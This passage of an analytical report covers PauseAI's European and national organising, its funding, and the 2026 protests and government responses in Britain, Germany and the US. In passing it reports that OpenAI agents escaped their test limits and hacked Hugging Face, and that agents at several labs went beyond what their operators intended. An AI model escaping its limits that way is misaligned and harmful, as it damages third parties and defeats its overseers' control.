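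He may have said both. The version about internal deployment is safer to rely on because it is more specific and claims less. Covering internal deployment would also fill a real gap. The Act's duties depend largely on a company offering its model in Europe, and campaigners fear that a system could escape control before anyone offers it to the public, perhaps while the company is using it to design its successor. On restrictions on development, the signatories have already promised not to proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. It would be a real advance if someone other than the company decided when it has to stop. Benifei was making a suggestion in a speech. He cannot rewrite the code, and companies that dislike a stricter one can decline to sign it.

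His speech shows how the Act can help campaigners. Unlike Britain, the EU already has a threshold, an office that supervises the companies above it and an official text that names loss of control as a risk, so a sympathetic politician can propose the next step without first convincing people that the danger is real. But a less sympathetic politician can point to the Act and reply that Europe has already dealt with the problem, and more strictly than anyone else. The industry has also complained about the Act, and in 2025 its complaints had more effect than any request for stricter rules.

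The Act probably makes it easier to win tougher supervision and harder to win a halt, because a politician who is worried about AI can support better enforcement and feel that this is enough. It also cannot deliver what PauseAI most wants. *G7 France*, a publication for the Evian summit, argues that even robust national rules are inadequate for a technology that crosses borders. European rules are inadequate too if a company trains a dangerous model in California and never sells it in Europe.

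PauseAI now uses an anecdote from the conference to explain its whole strategy. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, told the organisers that she agreed with them. In their summary, da Rui and Fournes write that she "could not act without public support", but later in the same article she "asked for more public support". The first sounds like a refusal and the second like encouragement, and neither quotes her directly. Letters from constituents might not settle the matter for her, because she won her seat on a party list that covers all of French-speaking Belgium and also has to satisfy the party members who rank its candidates. Twenty determined people can much more easily reach a British MP with 70,000 voters in one town.

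Within weeks, people who had attended the training founded PauseAI Belgium, and others launched what da Rui and Fournes call the largest AI safety events in Czechia that year. Several held follow-up meetings with their own members of the European Parliament. A group of volunteer lawyers began exploring lawsuits against governments for neglecting the risks of AI. Dutch campaigners won a similar case over climate change in 2019, when the Supreme Court ordered the state to cut emissions faster. Lawyers for a pause lack two things the Dutch campaigners could show the court: a scientific consensus on the harm and a target that the state was missing.

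## How the national groups are organised and funded

By mid-2026 PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. PauseAI Global, the central body, had enough money left for a few months. The PauseAI plan requires politicians to hear from their own voters, so most of the work has to happen inside each country. PauseAI had to let the national groups make their own decisions while keeping them part of the same campaign.

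### What a national group does

PauseAI's guide for national groups makes them responsible for lobbying, press work, events and strategy in their own countries. Most have no paid staff. PauseAI Global provides shared resources such as a sign-up system, leaflet designs, coaching and small grants. The groups are supposed to follow its strategy but adapt it, so the French group canvassed mayoral candidates, while the German group gathered support from professors.

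A central office writing to legislators across Europe has no votes in their constituencies. According to Wiblin, representatives take personal contact from constituents very seriously when it has taken the constituent some effort. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the funding appeal by da Rui and Fournes, recalled spending about six hours on a first email to a politician. At the co-founder's first meeting, a staffer said that frontier AI was not the MP's department and that no constituent had ever raised AI before. The Australian group now shares sample emails and compares the replies, and an experienced volunteer can accompany a newcomer to their first meeting. In Tasmania, one volunteer's letter was enough to get the offer of a meeting.

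To found a national group, a volunteer describes the plan on PauseAI's Discord server, contacts the central team, and sets up a group chat and social media accounts. The guide recommends a launch event with good speakers and some journalists, like the one Fournes held in France, and PauseAI Global refunds the cost. A later version adds monthly meetings with PauseAI's organising director and targets for recruitment. A group with up to 20 active members should bring in at least five sign-ups a month, and one with 20 to 50 members at least ten. A group that misses its target does not lose its place. The targets suggest that many of the groups are small.

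In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels from city to city to start local groups. The first step is to find a possible leader, either among existing volunteers or in effective altruism and AI safety circles. The travelling volunteer and local people then plan and advertise a first event. Once the group has joined the monthly call, the national organisers add it to a table of performance measures. They suggest topics and activities for its meetings, but local volunteers often try their own ideas, and other groups can copy the ones that work.

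The German organisers have good reason to prepare each group for losing its leader. Da Rui and Fournes admit that some early groups ended because one or two people got busy or moved away. Monthly reporting should reveal such trouble early, though someone still needs time to go and help.

### The federation

Before December 2025 about twenty people led PauseAI. Whoever attended a given meeting helped set its direction, and much of the decision-making took place on Discord. In November 2025 its website named Joep Meindertsma as chief executive and listed a leadership team that included the heads of the British, French and American groups.

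Fournes took over as chief executive in December, and Meindertsma stayed on the board. Fournes runs PauseAI Global with two other paid directors. According to PauseAI, Irina Tavera manages the national directors and Jonathan Moody handles messaging and the press. Decisions go into a shared database, and the rule is that anything not written down does not count. Senior volunteers and heads of national groups can advise through a council but no longer make decisions for the central organisation, though national leaders still have considerable freedom in their own countries.

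PauseAI Global became a Dutch foundation on 13 February 2024, according to PauseAI, several weeks after the British group became a company. A foundation in the Netherlands cannot simply give orders to a separate company in Britain, so the federation relies on agreements. In its charter, PauseAI describes a network of groups that share a mission, values and a message. Each group adopts a mission statement, a set of public positions, guidance on wording and a code of conduct. It can add to these documents but may not contradict them. It also uses the PauseAI name under a licence that PauseAI Global can withdraw.

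PauseAI Global plans to own the web domains and social media accounts that the groups depend on, because losing the licence would hurt a group much more if it also lost its website and followers. It had not finished taking them over by mid-2026, so an expelled group might still have been able to reach the same followers.

Every member signs the code of conduct, which covers events and online spaces. PauseAI asks members to criticise ideas rather than people and to report breaches to a designated safeguarding contact. The central organisation also has some control over groups through its small grants. A group must sign a memorandum of understanding when it applies, and Fournes and Tavera decide whether to fund it. They will not give a second grant to anyone who failed to complete and report on the work for the first.

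National groups speak to the press in their own countries but pass important or national requests to Moody. Local groups refer regional reporters to the national group. In Germany, local groups take press requests to Benjamin Schmidt, a co-lead of the national group, who contacts PauseAI Global. The other co-lead, the group's main lobbyist, deals with politicians. These rules make it less likely that a new volunteer will make up a policy on national radio, but a reporter on a deadline may not wait for two or three people to confer.

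### Two joint campaigns

The series of summits that began at Bletchley Park moved to India for a meeting from 16 to 20 February 2026. PauseAI asked supporters to sign a petition and email their politicians about the meeting. Twelve national groups took part in the campaign, the first that PauseAI had tried to coordinate across the federation. According to da Rui and Fournes, it produced thousands of signatures and thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries.

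Supporters apparently sent the emails through Activoice, a tool for sending a personalised message to a representative in under a minute. Each national group keeps its own list of politicians to target. The tool also counts the messages. Until its first campaign, PauseAI had no way of knowing how many people acted on its requests.

Da Rui and Fournes consider the India campaign a successful test. It showed that twelve groups, probably run mostly by volunteers, could make the same request at the same time. But Da Rui and Fournes do not report how any politician responded, and "thousands" of emails could mean only a few hundred per country.

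Activoice also fits poorly with the campaigners' own theory that letters impress politicians partly because people took the trouble to write them. A message that takes less than a minute is weaker evidence of commitment. The campaigners answer that quick messages supply the numbers, while experienced volunteers make the argument when they meet politicians. That seems reasonable as long as the meetings happen. If a politician receives 300 similar emails and no visitors, a staffer may just count the emails and do nothing more.

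The second joint campaign, about jobs, was still running in mid-2026. Da Rui and Fournes offer the French version as an example of what a strong group can do. They give no results for any other country, so the others probably did less.

They also acknowledge that most of the visible successes of early 2026, including the London march and the Brussels conference, were largely planned before the new leadership arrived. National groups carried them out, with staff, money and contacts from the centre. Those events are therefore good evidence of the groups' ability, but not that the charter works. PauseAI Global had built a rapid-response system but by mid-2026 had used it only once, to brief volunteers when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos.

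### Who pays

PauseAI operated on less than $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026, or about $200,000 a year, across more than fifteen countries. In one December appeal, it asked for €21,000 to give ten volunteers a stipend of €2,100 each for 2026. According to its list of achievements, PauseAI has also paid out more than €40,000 in small grants for volunteers' projects and receives advertising worth $10,000 a month from Google, whose offices its members picket. The advertising helps PauseAI recruit but cannot pay wages.

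PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 (roughly $130,000) a year, almost two-thirds of what the whole network had been spending in an average year. PauseAI Global had always paid the British group's bills, but under the federation each national group is meant to raise its own money, as PauseAI France already did. PauseAI Global could support the British group only until the end of June 2026, and in the spring Joseph Miller had no funding lined up after that. The federation thus gave national groups more independence and relieved PauseAI Global of a large expense.

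Once Miller had to find his own donors, he discovered that many would give only anonymously. Some work for AI companies and fear retaliation. Others support political candidates and do not want the industry's election funds to target them. But anonymous money could also come from an investor who wants protests outside a competitor's office. PauseAI UK therefore asks anyone giving more than £10,000 where the money comes from, whether they are acting for someone else and whether they have major financial interests in AI. Its board, made up of Miller and unpaid PauseAI veterans, must approve anonymous gifts, though outsiders still have to trust the board. Miller admitted that it was "a bit embarrassing" for a group that wants to make a pause respectable to have donors who will not support it openly.

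PauseAI US had much more to spend per country. At its projected budget of $440,000, it would spend more in less than a year and a half than PauseAI had spent in three years. A single grant to PauseAI US from the Future of Life Institute, in May 2026, matched PauseAI's average annual spending. One of PauseAI US's three employees, Alvaro Cuba, works on fundraising as its development director. PauseAI US also has American charitable status, and one reader of PauseAI's appeal was considering donating to it partly because most of the reader's donations had to come from an American charitable account.

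ControlAI is richer than either. Fournes put its budget at about ten times PauseAI's, which would be around $2 million a year if he meant PauseAI's average budget. This partly explains why ControlAI can employ people to brief politicians while PauseAI sends volunteers.

In their appeal, da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI's money would run out in October 2026. They asked for at least $300,000 a year, enough to keep the executive team and hold two training conferences. This "survival" budget was 50% above the past average because the central organisation now had salaries to pay. With about $1 million, they would hire a policy director, a fundraiser, an operations director and two regional organisers, and start groups in Asia. With $3.5 million, they would also pay for advertising campaigns and put senior lobbyists in places such as Britain and Brussels.

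When a reader asked what the volunteers had been told and what would happen if nobody filled the gap, PauseAI replied that it had just heard of a donation that should last another two months, which moved the deadline to about December. It said volunteers would take over the central work again if the money nearly ran out. There is no sign that this happened in October. But PauseAI's finances were still insecure, and on 25 November Gates wrote that grassroots groups remained very underfunded and that more money would help within weeks rather than months. Not every national group would have closed with the central organisation. A volunteer in Australia pointed out that PauseAI Australia did not depend on its money.

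### Whether to give

Several people who read the appeal liked PauseAI but hesitated to donate. One, who had marched in London in February, worried that PauseAI seemed to be avoiding the subject of extinction, possibly for tactical reasons. PauseAI's speaker at the march had not mentioned it, and the reader had noticed the same omission in British campaigns aimed at MPs. An Australian volunteer promised to have the matter raised at a meeting of the federation. A director of PauseAI Australia saw a real risk that PauseAI would become simply an anti-AI movement, and said that volunteers there always try to bring the conversation back to extinction.

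Da Rui and Fournes rely on the charter, the licence and approved messages to prevent such drift. Those rules could stop a national group from campaigning against data centres for their own sake, but they are less useful against drift that the leadership has chosen. PauseAI Global ran the campaign about jobs, and Miller deliberately presents unemployment and autonomous weapons as a way to get people concerned about the larger danger. This may well bring in more people, but the organisers then have to make sure that recruits come to care about that danger too.

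Other readers thought a mass movement was itself dangerous. One relayed a worry that companies or politicians could easily co-opt a large crowd of frightened people to pass rules that protected the leading developers. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, the American railway regulator, which critics have long accused of serving the railways. Another reader objected that this could happen to any regulator, whether or not a movement had demanded it, and that the argument gave no reason why doing nothing would be better. PauseAI accepted the danger but answered that a precise demand is harder to distort than general discontent. An Australian director gave the example of a meeting of national representatives where someone suggested ethical investment guidelines, and a colleague with experience of climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could use them as greenwash.

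In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) also thinks that people exaggerate the danger of involving the public, whom some of them treat as a "wild and crazy god". A French commenter who had worked on CeSIA's opinion survey argued that there will be a public movement about AI anyway, perhaps over jobs or copyright, so it is better to have one that concentrates on catastrophe. This is a good reason to want a group like PauseAI, though a donor still has to decide whether PauseAI can build such a movement.

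The evidence for that is thin. The same French commenter wanted PauseAI to survive and praised its contribution to the debate on French YouTube, but asked why the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. The commenter suspected that people might agree with PauseAI but not want to be seen with it. Fournes blamed PauseAI's lack of reach, noting that the institute had spent $17 million in 2024. He also said that people like Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle. This partly confirms the commenter's suspicion, because money alone will not persuade people who stay away for that reason.

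The marcher from London also corrected the appeal's account of the assembly that followed the march. Da Rui and Fournes had written that people who came because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". The marcher, who was there, saw no sign that anyone changed their mind, and thought extinction was in the final summary because some participants already believed in that risk. The error is small, but the appeal offered little other evidence that worries about present harms lead people to support a pause. Fournes is at least 80% confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years, but so far donors have little evidence for this.

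Another reader thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated, because PauseAI does not work in the United States or China, the countries that build frontier AI. Australian volunteers replied that allies can press both governments, and that countries outside the rivalry can propose a treaty without making it look like a surrender by either side. Wiblin likewise argues that a middle-sized power could set off a chain of responses by declaring a national emergency over AI. The reader guessed, without evidence, that a treaty was three times as likely to go through if it began with American policymakers as with Australian ones. Even if that is right, money spent outside the United States could be worthwhile if it influences politicians three times as easily as it would in Washington, where it has to compete with thousands of lobbyists.

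Donors who preferred to fund work in the United States could give to PauseAI US, but one reader refused to do so while Holly Elmore, who had repeatedly attacked the reader online, was associated with it. The reader also refused to give to PauseAI while it kept the same name and would not explain how closely the two organisations had once worked together. Others defended Elmore for telling employees of AI companies that their work was wrong. PauseAI replied that the history was too long for the appeal and promised a fuller answer when Fournes returned from leave. Later in 2026 it publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US, but it could not withdraw the name because PauseAI US had never joined the federation.

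## Britain and continental Europe, September to December 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". In a later post he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

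*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the opening post had more than 150 million views within two days. The later post had about 24 million. A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, so many fewer people will have read either post.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His reply had about 40 million views by the time Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected it with similar posts from others in the industry. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, said the fear was common among colleagues. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI declined to estimate the probability of extinction but called the pace of development terrifying.

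Hubinger's number was similar to earlier estimates by AI researchers. But he still worked for Anthropic, and his job was to prevent the outcome he described. Forlini also credits the timing. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and people were already anxious about data centres and jobs.

Forlini complained mainly that Coxon had published no documents or specific examples and had not suggested any law that frightened readers could support. PauseAI did have a demand that people could sign up to in a minute or two.

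### Tens of thousands of names

On 18 September, Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people had joined PauseAI UK's campaign in a matter of days. The number presumably came from the group, and it is unclear what signing up involved. By that count, Joseph Miller had passed his target of 10,000 people in about a week. But he had wanted people who would write to and visit their MPs, and most of the new supporters had probably only filled in a form.

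PauseAI UK demonstrated outside Downing Street on Tuesday 15 September, according to Foot, who interviewed Miller there. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates the protest to the following day. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes an emergency protest that Laiba Rehman helped to organise, which was probably this one. Rehman had put her astrophysics degree at Leicester on hold to campaign, and thought extinction could come within two years.

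That is much sooner than anything Hubinger had said. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, but Foot's article puts the risk at 10% by the end of this decade, which combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. Miller called 10% "somewhat optimistic" if nobody pauses. He also argued that a pause is easier to ask for than action on climate change, because nobody has to use less energy. This is true for voters, who could keep the AI products they have, but less true for a government that was relying on AI for economic growth.

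On the same Tuesday, Louise Haigh, Andy Burnham's deputy, told the Trades Union Congress's annual conference that the government must "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing AI. She promised to work with other countries on safety but did not mention a pause.

### Seventy signatures

Parliament had begun pressing ministers before Coxon resigned. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether the government still considered voluntary commitments from AI companies sufficient after the Hugging Face incident. She also objected that Matt Clifford had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Clifford had called a pause premature while organising the Bletchley summit.

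Three days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs about several cases over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had each reported at least one. In the statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he cited the institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The government would therefore probably have said more about AI that autumn even if Coxon had stayed in his job.

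Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September, by coincidence the day Coxon resigned. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support. The Commons was due to debate Sobel's bill again on 13 November, but the government had already opposed it.

On 11 September, in a letter published by ControlAI, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027. Stan reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, the Labour left-winger John McDonnell and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. ControlAI had probably begun collecting names before Coxon posted anything, since few letters attract 70 parliamentarians in three days.

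The number is impressive compared with ControlAI's earlier results. By May about 93 MPs and peers had signed its statement on superintelligence, which did not call for a ban. At least three-quarters as many were now willing to call for one, though it is unclear how many signed both. Former ministers and peers risk less by signing than ambitious backbenchers do, because most of them no longer expect a promotion.

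Burnham rejected the bill but partly accepted the second request. On the eve of the UN General Assembly, he told reporters that Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that warnings from people who know about AI had made Burnham think again. He did not want to become a "doom-monger", and he intended to assure Donald Trump that Britain would take a measured approach.

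This is the best evidence that the British campaign influenced the government. In the summer, Sobel had proposed putting AI on the G20's agenda. The parliamentarians repeated the idea, and Burnham adopted it within a fortnight. But he might have chosen AI anyway, because he was about to chair the G20 and needed a theme, and AI was being widely discussed around the world. He also did not adopt their proposed treaty to prohibit superintelligence.

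Domestic policy did not change that month. Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later Lord Wood, answering a written question for the Foreign Office, repeated that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. Narayan had taken the same position in Westminster Hall the previous December.

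### Burnham's four guardrails

In late November a cyberattack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister, that the world was at a "tipping point". He read out a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute was highly uncertain but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and the institute did not know whether this could continue without any human involvement.

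The institute also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). PauseAI had been making this argument since 2023 and concludes from it that nobody should build the more powerful systems yet, whereas Burnham wanted countries to agree on rules for building them.

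He proposed four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers are managing those risks.
- Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

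Burnham hopes the G20 will agree to the guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. Taken literally, the first guardrail could require a pause, since the institute had just told him that nobody can guarantee control of more powerful systems. But he did not say what should happen when a developer cannot meet it.

Most of the government's measures were meant to defend Britain from attacks. The Budget provided another £500 million, but this had to cover cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the testing of frontier AI. Burnham published the institute's letter, set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chaired, and ordered an investigation into the attack and a review of every department's defences. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which both PauseAI UK and ControlAI had tried to amend. The government's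 own new amendment would commit it only to reviewing whether the bill should cover government services. Burnham did not announce ControlAI's "kill switch" or any limit on training AI.

He did not announce an AI bill either. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wanted international agreement before introducing a dedicated domestic law. If the government waits for the Manchester summit, Labour's 2024 promise of binding regulation will be more than three years old before it introduces a bill. Judging by Burnham's first four months in office, Barker suspected in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) that the timetable could change dramatically. Meanwhile, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of an attack.

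The compact also depends on Trump, who posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The G20 is a better place to seek agreement than the G7 because China is a member. But a text that both the United States and China would sign may be very vague, and Britain itself refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in 2025.

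In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham credits the AI Security Institute, conversations with other leaders, and the AI companies themselves with changing his mind. Some people at the companies had told him that intervention was needed. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Byrne's committee had recommended many of the same principles two weeks earlier. PauseAI had marched to Downing Street nine days before, but Burnham's account suggests that briefings influenced him more than the march did.

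Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published. Burnham replied that he had spoken to Anthropic directly and that even the companies were worried about the lack of guardrails. Even if they are worried, the companies can still decide what to redact until there is a law.

### Two marches on the same route

On Saturday 21 November, PauseAI supporters marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. PauseAI called the march its largest rally so far and estimated the crowd at about 1,000. Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish state news agency, reported "hundreds" of protesters in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. One placard called AI the stupidest way to die, and another said it was not too late to regulate.

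Two weeks later, on 5 December, hundreds of people marched the same route with Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion. They carried giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Pull the Plug called the event "March Against the Machines", the same name as February's joint march in King's Cross.

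PauseAI and Pull The Plug published different demands. PauseAI wanted a moratorium on advanced AI until it was under democratic control and had safety checks that outsiders could verify. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for regulation and more democratic oversight. It lists concerns about misinformation, surveillance, copied work, data centres and harm to marginalised groups, but not about extinction. In the Telugu report *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, Kumar (2026) adds that marchers feared for jobs and expected AI to make society more unequal.

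PauseAI and Pull the Plug did not march together again, partly because members of each camp had complained that the other dominated the speeches at the February march. PauseAI also needed partners less than before, because it now had tens of thousands of new contacts and its subject was in the news every day. The warnings from inside the industry may have made a joint march harder for Pull the Plug to justify. Its supporters want to take decisions about AI away from technology companies, and in September the most prominent people warning of extinction worked for those companies.

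How the march was organised probably mattered too. Pull the Plug invited supporters to march in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, which suits a coalition of the left but not a group that wants Conservative MPs to feel welcome. After the march, it held a people's assembly to discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI, which its *Let People Control AI* describes as Britain's first major one. A march date that suited the people's assembly may not have suited PauseAI.

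The split was not hostile. Pull the Plug invited every organisation and individual concerned about AI, and a PauseAI supporter could have attended both marches. The demands people made at the marches were also more alike than the groups' written demands. Speakers at the PauseAI march asked the government for stricter regulation, according to Anadolu, and one of the December placards read "Stop AI before it stops us". A human rights committee of MPs and peers had already called for an AI law and an independent regulator, which most people at either march could have supported.

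Holding two marches instead of one may have helped the movement as a whole. If few people attended both, more people protested in those two weeks than on any single day before. But marchers at the first asked for a halt to frontier AI and those at the second asked for fewer data centres, so a minister could reasonably have concluded that AI's opponents do not agree on what they want.

### Does turnout double every seven months?

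PauseAI UK has claimed that turnout at its protests doubles every seven months. In September, Miller more loosely described three years of growth to Foot as "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI". Turnout at the two big London marches of 2026 provides a rough test of the claim.

If a crowd grows at a constant rate, its doubling time is the time between two counts divided by the number of doublings. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the crowds:

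doubling time = elapsed time ÷ log₂(later crowd ÷ earlier crowd)

Transformer estimated the crowd on 28 February at 300. Growth from 300 to 1,000 by 21 November, about 8.7 months later, is 1.74 doublings, or one every five months. But the February march was a joint one, and Miller first estimated that PauseAI had brought only half the crowd. "Hundreds" in November could also mean 600.

| February | November | Doublings | Doubling time |
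|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (everyone) | 1,000 | 1.74 | 5.0 months |
| 150 (PauseAI's share) | 1,000 | 2.74 | 3.2 months |
| 300 (everyone) | 600 | 1.00 | 8.7 months |
| 150 (PauseAI's share) | 600 | 2.00 | 4.4 months |

Seven months is well inside this range, so the marches are consistent with the claim, but they barely support it. If crowds doubled every seven months, a crowd of 300 in February would have grown to about 710 by November and a crowd of 150 to about 360, and a reporter could describe either as "hundreds".

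The first row of the table also compares a journalist's estimate with an organiser's. By the organisers' figures for both marches, attendance doubled from 500 to 1,000 in almost nine months.

A bigger problem is that two counts can't show that growth is exponential, because they fit a straight line or a sudden jump just as well. A jump seems quite likely here, since Miller himself told Foot that everything had "completely changed" the week before. PauseAI UK's protest in June 2025 drew about 75 people and its share of the February march was about 150, which is one doubling in eight months. If 1,000 people really came in November, the next doublings took about three months each. That looks more like the effect of Coxon's resignation than steady growth.

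The turnout PauseAI can expect by the Manchester summit, a year after the November march, depends heavily on which growth curve is used. A crowd of 1,000 that doubles every five months would reach about 5,300. If the crowd instead grows by 80 people a month, the average rate between the two marches, it would reach about 2,000. If the autumn was a one-off jump, it would still be 1,000, or fewer once news coverage fades. PauseAI could find out which curve is right by having someone independent count the crowds at its next few protests in the same way each time.

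Even if 1,000 people marched, that was no more than one in twenty of the new supporters, assuming "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But many supporters presumably live too far from London to come for an afternoon.

### Ninety people at the Brandenburg Gate

Germans heard the same warnings, but far fewer of them protested. PauseAI held a rally in Berlin in mid-September, after the heads of large AI companies had warned about superintelligence over the weekend. It was one of the first such rallies in Germany, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* ("Why worry about AI brings only a few people onto the streets").

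The article profiles Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign and now co-leads PauseAI Germany. He had thought about superintelligence as a computer science student more than ten years earlier but did nothing, because he assumed that it was at least 50 years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they could not control, and that if somebody did, others would deal with it. About two years ago he changed his mind after studying AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins. If a specialist in a related field took that long to take the risk seriously, most people probably do not yet.

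However, a large majority of Germans supported slowing AI development in a survey that the Protestant news agency epd reported that week (*Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung*, 2026). The headline refers to a pause, but the text describes a slowdown. An earlier French survey had found similar views.

Fersen (2026) offers another explanation in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung*. He argues that much of the German public sees talk of superintelligence as Silicon Valley marketing, and traces the idea to a 2023 commentary on netzpolitik.org that called AI hype the best marketing that technology companies could wish for. Fersen considers this idea mistaken. Companies do use the word "superintelligence" to sell things, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he promised everyone a personal superintelligence, but he thinks critics who dismiss the danger as marketing are repeating an argument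 made by people who want to develop AI faster.

September's warnings could have strengthened either view. Weizenbaum-Institut's *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*, an interview with Sebastian Koth, who studies digital markets, looks for economic and political interests that would explain why companies request rules that restrict them. Suspicion of the companies is sensible, but it explains Hubinger's reply poorly, because admitting that Anthropic has no plan for controlling its future products is unlikely to help sell them. Suspicion alone cannot explain the small rallies either, because hundreds of people marched in London even though British sceptics, as Foot noted, also suspected a marketing ploy.

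PauseAI Germany rallied again on 1 November, the day before the federal government's annual digital summit. About 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). They asked Germany to start negotiating an international AI agreement with the other EU countries and partners such as Britain. PauseAI Germany now had 15 local groups, and 153 professors had signed its appeal, up from 152 earlier.

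Ninety people is about as many as PauseAI UK attracted in June 2025. The German group had little experience of drawing crowds because it had concentrated on professors and members of the Bundestag, but its request fitted Burnham's plans. Germany belongs to the G20, so its government will have to decide what it wants from the Manchester Compact whether or not anyone protests.

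## The United States, September to December 2026

Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, so American campaigners could protest at their offices, but few people joined them. On Thursday 17 September, about two dozen protesters gathered outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). PauseAI US had brought dozens of people to OpenAI's office in February 2024, long before extinction was in the news every day.

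The timing of the march should have helped it. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Two days later Sam Altman of OpenAI named losing control of the future to AI as one of two ways progress could go very badly. Barmann (2026) announced the march in *Tuesday Morning Topline* and noted that OpenAI had also postponed its plan to sell shares to the public.

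On the Friday, a "small but vocal contingent" marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an emergency response, according to Eastman (2026) in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. On 5 October a small group held up signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

Perhaps the executives' statements made these protests seem less necessary. Protesters used to complain that the companies would not admit the danger, and now two chief executives had admitted it. The remaining goal was to make all the companies slow down together, which only a government could do.

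### Fifty walkouts

Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, launched in August, the month before Coxon resigned. On Tuesday 20 October it held a National Walkout to Freeze AI, with rallies in 50 cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Protesters wanted AI development halted so that Congress and the public could set rules for it.

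About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, as many as had stood outside Dreamforce. Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable spoke, as did Max Blair of Stop the AI Race, which had organized the September protest. The signs included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

In Boston the organisers expected students from seven universities and colleges, including Harvard and MIT, at the Massachusetts State House. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) lists jobs, democracy, the environment and public safety among the planned subjects. Dozens of people turned up. Matt Bach, president of the state's largest teachers' union, told them that "our schools are not feeding troughs for AI investors" (Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally* (2026)). He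 was objecting to what companies already sell to schools, and a pause on training would not remove existing chatbots from classrooms.

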